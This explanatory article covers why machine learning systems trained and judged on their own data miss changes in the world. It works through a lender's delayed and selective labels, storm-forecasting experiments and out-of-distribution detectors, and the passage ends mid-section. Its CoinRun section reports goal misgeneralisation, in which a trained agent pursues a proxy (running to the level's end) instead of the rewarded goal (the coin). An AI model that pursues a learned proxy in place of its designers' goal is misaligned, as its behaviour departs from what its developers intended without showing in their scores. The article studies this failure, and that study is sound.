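# Machine learning systems that learn and are judged only from inside their own loop: why they miss changes in the world, and how outside feedback can be supplied

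## What is a closed loop in machine learning, and what lies outside it?

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Spam filters, credit scores, programs that read medical scans and chatbots all work this way. Someone has to collect the examples, test the system and monitor it once it is in use. Often all three jobs rely on the same data, which the operator already holds or which came in through the system's own decisions and outputs. This is a closed loop. It may do little harm while the world keeps to the pattern of the old data. But when the world changes, or when the system makes a kind of mistake that never gets recorded, the operator's figures can look normal while the system gets worse.

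### Training, testing and what a test can vouch for

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, uses pairs of an input x (a loan application, an X-ray, an email) and a label y, the correct answer or observed outcome for that case (repaid or not, tumour or not, spam or not). Labels can be slow to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives delays of several days for most card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical outcomes.

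The developer also picks a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how bad it is to predict one thing when another is true. The simplest choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but mistakes need not all cost the same. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook, uses a fire alarm: a missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. Training then means searching a large family of prediction rules for a rule f whose average loss on the n examples in hand is low:

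L̂(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The developer wants a low expected loss L(f) on future cases. Nobody can compute L(f) directly, because it is an average over a probability distribution (roughly, how often each kind of input occurs with each kind of answer) that nobody has seen in full. The distribution that produced the training examples is called the training distribution.

The average over the training examples is a flattering substitute for L(f). Take a rule that gives every new case the label of the most similar training case. On the training set it makes no mistakes at all, since every training case is most similar to itself, and this perfect score is worthless as a forecast. The usual remedy is to hold some labelled examples back, train without them, and measure the loss on those. Seldin explains why this works: the rule does not depend on the held-out cases, so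 a held-out case could change places with a fresh case from the same distribution and the rule would stay as it was. The held-out average is therefore an unbiased estimate of L(f), too high on some draws and too low on others but right on average. (It loses this property as soon as the developer uses the same held-out set to choose between models.)

All of this depends on the condition "from the same distribution". *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. More test images from the engine would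 not have revealed the problem, since they would have had the same texture.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, argue that nobody can verify "even in principle" the assumption that past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. They prefer a guarantee that doesn't use probability, in which the error on a new sample is at most the error on the old sample plus a term for how dissimilar the two samples are. A held-out test, however large, cannot measure that dissimilarity before the new sample exists.

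### Three ways in which the world can move

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution met in use. The standard way to sort shifts starts from the fact that the joint probability of input and label splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

P(y|x) is the probability of the label y given the input x. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, names each shift after the factor that changes.

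In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The inputs come in different proportions, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. An example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. During an epidemic, for example, more of a clinic's patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, a patient with the same symptoms can get a different label.

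These shifts differ in how much they change the inputs. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs themselves, so anyone can observe it. Label shift usually changes them too, because P(x) is a mixture of the input distributions for each label, and changing the labels' proportions changes the mixture. Concept drift may not change the inputs at all. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case of a world in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same. It points out that nobody could distinguish that world from an unchanged one by looking only at the pictures.

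The three types are idealisations, and a real event will usually mix them.

### Where the signals come from

A machine learning system is a closed loop if its training data, evaluation and monitoring all come from existing data, the system's own outputs, or cases that its decisions produced. A pure case would be a language model that learns from text by earlier models, is graded by another copy of itself, and is monitored only through its own confidence scores. An outside signal is information about whether the system is right that does not depend on the system's own outputs or choices. For a diagnostic model, a laboratory result for a patient picked at random is an outside signal. An inspector's report on a bridge that a model had passed as safe is also an outside signal, provided that the inspector would have gone there anyway.

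Many systems fall somewhere in between, and evaluation is the easiest part to misjudge because a held-out test seems like an independent check. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, stresses that developers use such a test to infer a model's error on the target population, not to measure it directly. The inference is sound when they actively sample test cases from that population. But most data sets today are collected passively, as a by-product of some social system. A film recommender, for instance, collects ratings for the films it recommends. Nickel proves that without strong assumptions about the system that produced such data, no method of estimating the error is valid for most of that system.

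Control engineers use "closed loop" to mean nearly the opposite, which causes confusion. IEEE's page *Closed Loop Systems* defines a closed-loop system as one that measures its output, compares the measurement with a reference and corrects the difference. A thermostat is closed-loop, whereas a boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same hours however warm the house is. Antsaklis (2011) explains in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* that engineers use feedback because they are uncertain about the process they control. By the engineers' definition, a machine learning model that nobody checks against the world is open-loop.

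In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply the control theory term "feedback loop" to any machine learning system whose decisions feed back into its own inputs, data or outcomes. As they note, control theory does not treat feedback as a fault in itself. Feedback becomes a problem when it covers only part of the world. One of their examples is credit algorithms, which get repayment data only from people who received a loan, so the data do not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

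### A lender at the start of a recession

Credit makes a good running example because it has nearly every difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people a month apply to a lender for a loan. A model built from the lender's past loans estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender approves the 600 with the lowest estimated risk and refuses the other 400. Twelve months after approval, the lender records the label, which is whether the borrower at any point missed three monthly payments in a row. (A real lender would look at missed payments sooner, but leaving them out keeps the delay simple.) In ordinary times, 5% of approved borrowers default, or 30 of each month's 600. Then, one January, a recession begins, and the default rate is 10% for loans made from that month on.

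The labels that arrive that January are for loans made the January before, which ran their full term before the recession. They include 30 defaults, as expected. By July, the incoming labels are for loans that spent about half their term in the recession, and defaults have started to rise slowly. The lender doesn't get the first labels for loans it made during the recession until the following January. By then it has approved 7,200 of them, and 360 more will default than it planned for.

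The lender's measure of quality may not help much either. A common choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the lender, it is the chance that a random defaulter had a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs labels, so in the first months of the recession it describes the previous year's loans. Even with instant labels, it could miss the problem. If the recession were a pure label shift, defaults would become more common but defaulters and repayers would each look the same as before, so AUROC would not change even though every predicted risk would now be too low. By contrast, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) shift with the mix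 of labels even when the model separates the classes as well as ever, which can set off false alarms.

So which of the lender's errors can it find out about, and when? It helps to sort them by where they leave a trace.

Some changes are visible in the inputs. Layoffs bring in applicants who have just lost a job or who live on savings, and few such people took out loans in the years that supplied the training data, so the model's estimates for them are based on very little data. The lender can notice this on the day the applications come in, without any labels, by comparing new applications with old ones. An out-of-distribution detector automates that comparison by flagging individual inputs that seem not to come from the training distribution. An unusual applicant is only a hint of a problem, however, because the model may still score these applicants well.

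Other errors show up only in labels that arrive late. Many applicants look like last year's, with the same salaries, job titles and debts, but their employers are about to cut staff, which the application form doesn't record. P(x) has not changed, but P(y|x) has. The lender can't detect this from the forms, so it has to wait for repayments or get information about the economy from another source.

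When the lender refuses applicants who would have repaid, those errors are never visible inside the loop. Suppose that 280 of the 400 people refused each month would have repaid. If the true number were 200 or 380, every figure in the lender's books would be the same, even ten years from now. The recession did not cause this problem, because the lender also refused good applicants during the boom and had no record that they would have repaid. Repayment is a selective label, meaning an outcome that the operator observes only for the cases a decision let through.

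Prati and de Faria have a compact way to write the difference between late and never. For case k, the label is available at time t only if this product equals 1:

(1 if k + Δₖ ≤ t, otherwise 0) · Aₖ

Δₖ is the delay before the label for case k arrives, and Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever obtains that label and 0 otherwise. For an approved loan, Aₖ is 1 and Δₖ is twelve months, so the lender only has to wait. For a refused applicant, Aₖ is 0, so no label arrives however long the lender waits. The remedy is to lend to a random fraction b of the applicants the model would refuse, which sets Aₖ to 1 for those cases. If b = 0, the lender observes no outcomes in the refused region and cannot validate any correction there.

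Lenders rarely approve applications at random, because it costs money. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, was an exception. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39% of Monedo's 39,579 ordinary approved loans went bad, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it approved at random. Some people in the random sample repaid loans that Monedo would normally have refused them, which the company could learn only by setting its model aside.

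## Why does a trained system keep doing what it learned after the world changes?

When the recession begins, the lender's model doesn't change. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model fitted past loans, are the same as they were in December, so an applicant with a given salary and debts gets the same risk score as before. It is harder to explain why a rule that fitted the old world so well can be so wrong in the new one, and why training it again often doesn't help.

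### The data leave the rule open

Every term in the average loss L̂(f) belongs to a training example, so what f would do with any other input does not enter the sum. Now take two rules, f and g, that give the same answer on every input the training distribution can produce. Then

L̂(f) = L̂(g) and L(f) = L(g)

so no amount of training data can separate them, and neither can a held-out test from the same distribution. On a new distribution that includes inputs where f and g differ, one of them may be right every time and the other wrong every time. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, and philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination.

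Suppose that in the lender's old records, the people with long-held jobs were the same people who worked for large firms. A model could lower the risk score for long tenure or for a large employer, and every past loan would get the same score either way. The difference starts to matter when large firms lay people off, or when someone applies after twenty years of working in a corner shop.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the system's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network design and training algorithm to arrive at some rules sooner than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect training to favour a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in uses simpler features or yields reward more often along the way. Neither property has much to do with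 whether the stand-in will keep working after the world changes.

The finished network then applies its rule to everything. It multiplies and adds its way from input to output in a fixed sequence, and any input in the right format produces an answer. The calculation has no step at which it stops because no training example was anywhere near. (Designers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs, but it is an extra part with its own errors.)

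Retraining on recent data works if the data include cases that the current rule gets wrong, with labels that reveal the mistake. If f and g still agree on all the new cases, each case adds the same amount to L̂(f) as to L̂(g), and the tie remains. If f already gets them all right, its loss cannot fall further, so training does not push the model away from it. The lender is in a worse position because its labels arrive a year late, so in the first months of the recession monthly retraining pulls the model towards the old rule.

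### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues showed how two rules can work equally well in training using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with points as the reward. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same place. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

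Getting the coin and running right had earned the same points throughout training. A program generated a new layout for each level, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end.

The name for this is goal misgeneralisation: in new conditions a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than the goal that the designers rewarded. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the system just flounders. To make the difference exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that a system takes. One, p_agt(τ), averages over policies that pursue some goal, and the other, p_dev(τ), averages over policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation means low reward in the new environment together with

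p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average over the system's paths. In a small grid world, where they could calculate both sides, a policy that headed for the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in anything larger, so for CoinRun itself the researchers had to infer the goal from behaviour.

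They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall rather than simply to the right, by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how many points to expect, produced its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy for the coin (being near the wall) from the one learned by the part that chooses the agent's moves (going right), although both were trained on the same games.

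In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked its way, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because only the designers knew whether they meant the colour or the shape.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a score can hide the problem. An agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding lava and monsters.

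When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent could then cope with coins placed anywhere. In mazes, the agent kept using location until the area in which the goal could appear was quite large. Another 100,000 levels with the goal in its usual place would have changed nothing. The varied levels helped in all these cases because the researchers already knew to separate the goal from its usual location.

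### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

The CoinRun failure was set up deliberately in a toy environment. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable experiment on a real forecasting model, FourCastNet. This neural network predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. The researchers made 25 models by training FourCastNet on five versions of the 1979 to 2015 data, five times each from different random starting weights. They then tested the models on the 20 Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class, in ERA5 for 2018 to 2023.

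| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere (also a quarter of the data) | Far too weak |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Storms there intensify, many to Category 5 |
| Category 3–5 storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Storms there intensify, many to Category 5 |

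The second row rules out the explanation that the third version just had less data. Hurricane Lee of 2023 illustrates the gap. Lower pressure at the centre means a stronger storm, and the researchers put the threshold for Category 5 at 970 hectopascals. Almost all of the 255 forecasts by each of the first two versions went below it. The third version, which had no strong storms in its data, had Lee weakening at first in every forecast, and none went below 980 hectopascals in five days. It predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with nothing to indicate that the forecast might be wrong.

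The researchers also started some forecasts after the storm had passed the cut-off they had used to remove storms from the training data. Even with correct, current information about a violent cyclone as input, the model forecast that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in its training data. So up-to-date input does not by itself correct a rule learned from old data.

By the usual measures, this model matched the full version on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. A forecaster who had only the global scores would have had no reason to prefer either version.

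In the last two rows of the table, removing strong storms from one ocean did much less harm than removing them from all. In the Western Pacific, the model forecast 3 of the 13 storms about as well as the full version did. It had evidently learned something from strong storms elsewhere, which worked the same way. The training data without strong cyclones still contained plenty of very low pressures from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help, because winds and pressure are related differently in those storms.

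*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a partly different team, named the two possibilities. Extrapolation means forecasting an unprecedented event from weaker local ones, and translocation means forecasting it from equally strong ones elsewhere. The paper examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm dropped 60 mm of rain around the city in twelve hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while a third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm. The training data included many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues found signs that the models had learned from those storms and no evidence of extrapolation. However, they did not retrain the models without those storms,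 so the evidence is less conclusive than it is for cyclones.

Learning from other places also has limits. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on the map broke the record for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate than the leading physics-based model over all weather, but less accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. Their errors on the records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Many of these values would be ordinary in some other part of the world, so having comparable temperatures in the data is not enough. Some of the shortfall may come from how the AI models are built, since they all issue a single best forecast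 and usually train on squared error, which smooths out peaks.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Researchers can delete storms from a weather archive and train a model again. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model whose training data the company keeps secret. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this for vision-language models, which take images and text together. It starts with photographs of everyday scenes and city streets in which people have already listed the objects. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then score how well each object's name fits the photograph. If the score is low, or some other name scores higher, the pair of name and photograph is marked as out of distribution. Pairs marked by both models go into the hard set, and pairs marked by only one go into the easier set. Typical cases are background objects that have little to do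 with the main scene, or objects in an unusual form.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about images. Half ask whether a given object is present and half ask whether it is absent, so a model that always says yes scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Easier set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 73% | 65% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% | 64% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 92% | 72% | 58% |

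A prompt to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 64% to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 92% to 78%.

I would not put too much weight on the size of these drops.

The models are old by late-2026 standards, and part of the drop comes from selection, because the hard set consists of cases that were hard for two other models. A half-hidden bicycle is difficult to spot however many bicycles the training data contained. Lin and colleagues answer that such pairs hardly overlap with the training data of the open models they examined. The more durable finding is that the objects themselves are common, so including a category in training does not cover all the ways it can appear.

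### Do scale, fresh information and tools remove the problem?

A serious counterargument is that frozen weights hardly matter, because the largest models train on so much text and so many images that little is new to them, and they can read what is new in a document, look it up or calculate it with a tool.

Breadth does help, and the storm experiments show how: strong cyclones in one ocean partly make up for their absence in another. But no archive contains next year. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, a position paper, accept that scale improves much behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and then argue for a limit, which they call the parameter coverage ceiling. Let Θ be all the weight settings θ′ that developers could reach by practical adjustments to a model. The inputs the model can be made to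 handle are

R(Θ) = { x : for some θ′ in Θ, the expected loss of f_θ′ on x is at most ε }

where ε is the error that users will tolerate. Everything outside R(Θ) is above the ceiling. They place two kinds of input there: questions whose answers depend on information the model never received, such as later events or private documents, and problems that need exact calculation beyond what the network can do.

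The paper announces a proof but only sketches it, and its claim depends heavily on the word "practical". Some setting of the weights would make the model output the winner of yesterday's election, but nobody can find that setting without learning who won. Once someone supplies the result, further training can put it into the weights and raise the ceiling. A larger network trained on the same archive would lack the result too. For new facts, then, the limit is on the information that reaches the model, not on what a network can represent, and that version of the claim is hard to dispute. The argument about exact calculation is weaker because it relies on experiments from 2023 and on theoretical limits that the paper only mentions.

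The best evidence for the optimistic reply comes from hurricanes. WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model, starts every forecast from a current analysis of the atmosphere. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, all later than its training data. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised regional model, a gain about as large as physics-based models had made in a decade. A model with frozen weights can therefore work very well on new storms when it is given fresh observations.

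This is consistent with the experiment with the missing cyclones, because WeatherNext Cyclones had strong storms to learn from. Besides the global weather archive, it trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones and the winds that experts recorded for them. For each test year, the developers retrained it on data up to the previous December. Alet and colleagues credit this extra training with getting around the scarcity of extreme events.

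A comparison with similar models suggests how much the extra records matter. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, which uses the same kind of network, and an earlier model called GenCast. FGN located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 cases they compared from 2025. But both AI models underestimated peak winds. Their developers had trained them first on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and then on newer analyses with stronger winds. Their forecast winds still stayed closer to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues warn that this resemblance doesn't prove the early training was the cause. It would be expected, though, if later training only partly overwrites an earlier rule.

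Weather is also an unusually favourable case, because every forecast can be checked within days and the forecast doesn't change the storm's path. The lender waits a year to find out whether its predictions were right, and it never finds out for the people it refused.

The remaining option is to use tools. Wang and colleagues propose "agentic systems" that diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose a response, use something outside the model if necessary, and check the result, starting again if the check fails. Such a system would send a question about yesterday's news to a search engine and a twenty-digit multiplication to a calculator. The set of inputs it can handle is R(Θ) plus whatever the outside resources make possible, so it cannot be smaller than R(Θ). They call this "tautological by design", and it describes what is possible, not how well any system performs. They concede that searches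 can return wrong documents and that errors can build up over many steps, though they point out that a person can inspect a retrieved document more easily than a network's weights. They also acknowledge that many existing systems meet only some of the paper's conditions.

Two of the four steps are weak points. One of the checks Wang and colleagues list is self-consistency, which compares several answers from the same model, so a mistake the model makes every time will pass. The diagnosis matters even more because, to save time, they would run the full procedure only when the system flags an input as unfamiliar and let familiar inputs take a quick route. The date in a question about yesterday's election is enough to prompt a search. But an applicant whose employer is about to close fills in the same form as last year's applicants did, and nothing on it would prompt the system to look for news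 about the employer.

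## Can a model tell that an input is unlike its training data?

A system that searches for fresh information only when an input looks unfamiliar needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to do this by computing a score s(x) for each input x and flagging the input if the score falls below a threshold. Developers usually have no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they set the threshold using only inputs from the training distribution, by convention so that 95% of them pass.

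Researchers then report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that also pass at that threshold. "Positive" here means that the detector accepted the input as ordinary. Random scores would give an FPR@95 of 95%. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 1,000 monthly applicants are of a kind missing from its records, and that its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. It flags 45 of the 900 ordinary applicants and 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The other 60 unfamiliar applicants get a risk score with no warning. The other common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input.

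### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest detectors reuse a classifier that the developer has already trained. The network first turns the input into a list of numbers z, its features, and then turns the features into one number per class, the logits f₁ to f_K. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / [ exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K) ]

The maximum softmax probability, a baseline from 2016, is the largest of them:

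s(x) = max_k p_k

A simple way to detect an unfamiliar input is to check how much probability the model gives its top answer. Ideally, a classifier of cats and dogs would give "cat" a probability near 100% for a clear photograph of a cat, and give each animal closer to 50% for a photograph of an aeroplane. Dozens of more elaborate methods have followed, but this one is still highly competitive, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

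Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 1 and 1 give a largest probability of 96%, and so do logits of 15, 11 and 11. The energy score keeps the overall level:

s(x) = T · log[ exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T) ]

When the temperature, T, is set to 1, the lower set of logits scores 5.0 and the higher set scores 15.0. An input that resembles none of the classes may produce low logits for every class, which gives it a low energy score even if one logit is much higher than the others.

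Other detectors ignore the logits and use the features. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training examples in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary in each direction and together. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from z to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that a higher score still means a more ordinary input:

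s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary. If the lender applied the formula directly to its application forms, three extra jobs in the past year might count for more than an extra €10,000 in salary, because salaries vary a lot and the number of jobs doesn't.

A developer can also train several networks from different random starting weights and see whether they agree. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and it splits the uncertainty of such an ensemble into two parts:

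entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

If every network in the ensemble gives 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the photograph is probably ambiguous, and the disagreement is zero. If half the networks give 100% to cat and the other half give 100% to dog, disagreement accounts for all of the uncertainty. Many researchers use disagreement as an OOD score because they expect networks trained on the same data to differ most where the data constrains their predictions least.

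### Density and typicality

A detector can also model the inputs directly. A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of an input under the training distribution, and the detector flags every input with a low value. This can fail badly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the OOD inputs were photographs of house numbers, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.091, which means that a house number got a higher likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph about 91% of the time.

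Part of the explanation is that the point of highest density may look nothing like a typical example. If d independent numbers are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. But a draw nearly always lies at a distance of about √d from that point, which is about 32 for 1,000 numbers. A typicality test therefore flags inputs for which some summary, such as this distance, is unusually low or high. One such test reached an AUROC of 0.870 on the house numbers, but its AUROC was only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from 100 other classes.

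Li and colleagues object that the choice of summary is arbitrary. If the test used the average of the d numbers, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw, the all-zeros point would look typical.

They also have a more basic objection to density. Whether x is more likely to be OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and a model of the ordinary inputs supplies only the denominator. In their example, ordinary inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the ordinary inputs is centred on 0, so it gives 2 and −2 the same score, although −2 is very unlikely to be OOD. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A model centred absurdly far to the left ranks all inputs from smallest to largest and gets 0.92, the best possible result. Something similar happened with features from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled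 photographs: as Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit the ordinary images worse, it became better at detecting OOD images.

### What the benchmarks count as unfamiliar

Nobody can collect a fair sample of all inputs unlike the training data, so researchers treat one data set as ordinary and another as out-of-distribution (OOD). Tests are called far-OOD when the two sets differ clearly in subject and style, as handwritten digits and colour photographs do, and near-OOD when they are similar, like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. OpenOOD v1.5 is a standard collection of these tests. When ImageNet is the ordinary data set, the OOD sets include photographs of textures and of plants and animals, as well as two harder near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO.

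The results depend heavily on the pairing. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier and took the best result for each OOD set:

| OOD images | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The labels behind such figures are not fully reliable. Several OOD sets contain pictures of ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts those pictures is marked wrong. OOD images from a different source may also differ in ways unrelated to their subject, and a detector can use those differences to identify them.

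ImageNet has the opposite problem, because some of its supposedly ordinary images belong to none of its 1,000 classes. An earlier project, ReImageNet, checked all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 did contain an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

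At the usual threshold, a detector flags 2,500 of the 50,000 validation images, and all of them count as false alarms. If the detector were perfect, about a quarter of those 2,500 would be images it was right to flag. Existing detectors miss most of the 655 such images, so the distortion in older results is probably smaller.

The 655 images also form a new benchmark, Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose ordinary and OOD images went through the same collection process. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with all 21 detectors, and every combination had an FPR@95 of at least 64%. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had already missed every one of these images, so this result is not an estimate for unfamiliar photographs in general.

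### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas cannot solve the problem. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier favours one of its classes. The Mahalanobis score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training examples. Neither approach measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and a network trained only to separate its own classes is not trained to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

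Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of its test images correctly. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks do little to distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

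Ordinary inputs can also look like OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

They then tested 14 ImageNet models against three OOD sets. On average, each of the four logit-based scores let more than 60% of the OOD images pass as ordinary at the usual threshold, and the maximum softmax probability let 66.5% pass. With the largest model, that score let 45% to 56% pass. Detection was worse on text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on data like its training data. When the sentences came from image captions instead, at least 95% passed as ordinary, no better than with random scores.

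One could reply that the features do contain the necessary information and that the scores just use it badly. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. They called it an oracle, because a real detector would not have the OOD examples. If even the oracle confused the two groups, they counted its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error. For the largest model, which had been through pre-training on internet-scale data, this was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set. (A more flexible classifier might find patterns that a linear one misses, so the true limit could be lower.)

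Much of the remaining error arose because irrelevant features obscured useful information. When the researchers limited the Mahalanobis score to the directions that best separated ordinary images from one particular OOD set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect cannot choose the right directions in advance.

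Li and colleagues make a different argument against ensembles. As the amount of training data grows, the members should converge and disagree less, but OOD inputs will still exist. In an experiment with three classes, an approximation of this kind of uncertainty became worse at detecting OOD inputs as they added ordinary data. The argument depends on enough data singling out one rule, which doesn't always happen, as CoinRun showed. When two rules fit the training data equally well, an ensemble could in principle reveal this by disagreeing when the coin moves, but only if some members had learned each rule. Networks with the same design and training algorithm may well all learn the same one.

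### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

If the missing ingredient is information about OOD inputs, the developer can try to supply some. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss, which pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes on a collection of outliers:

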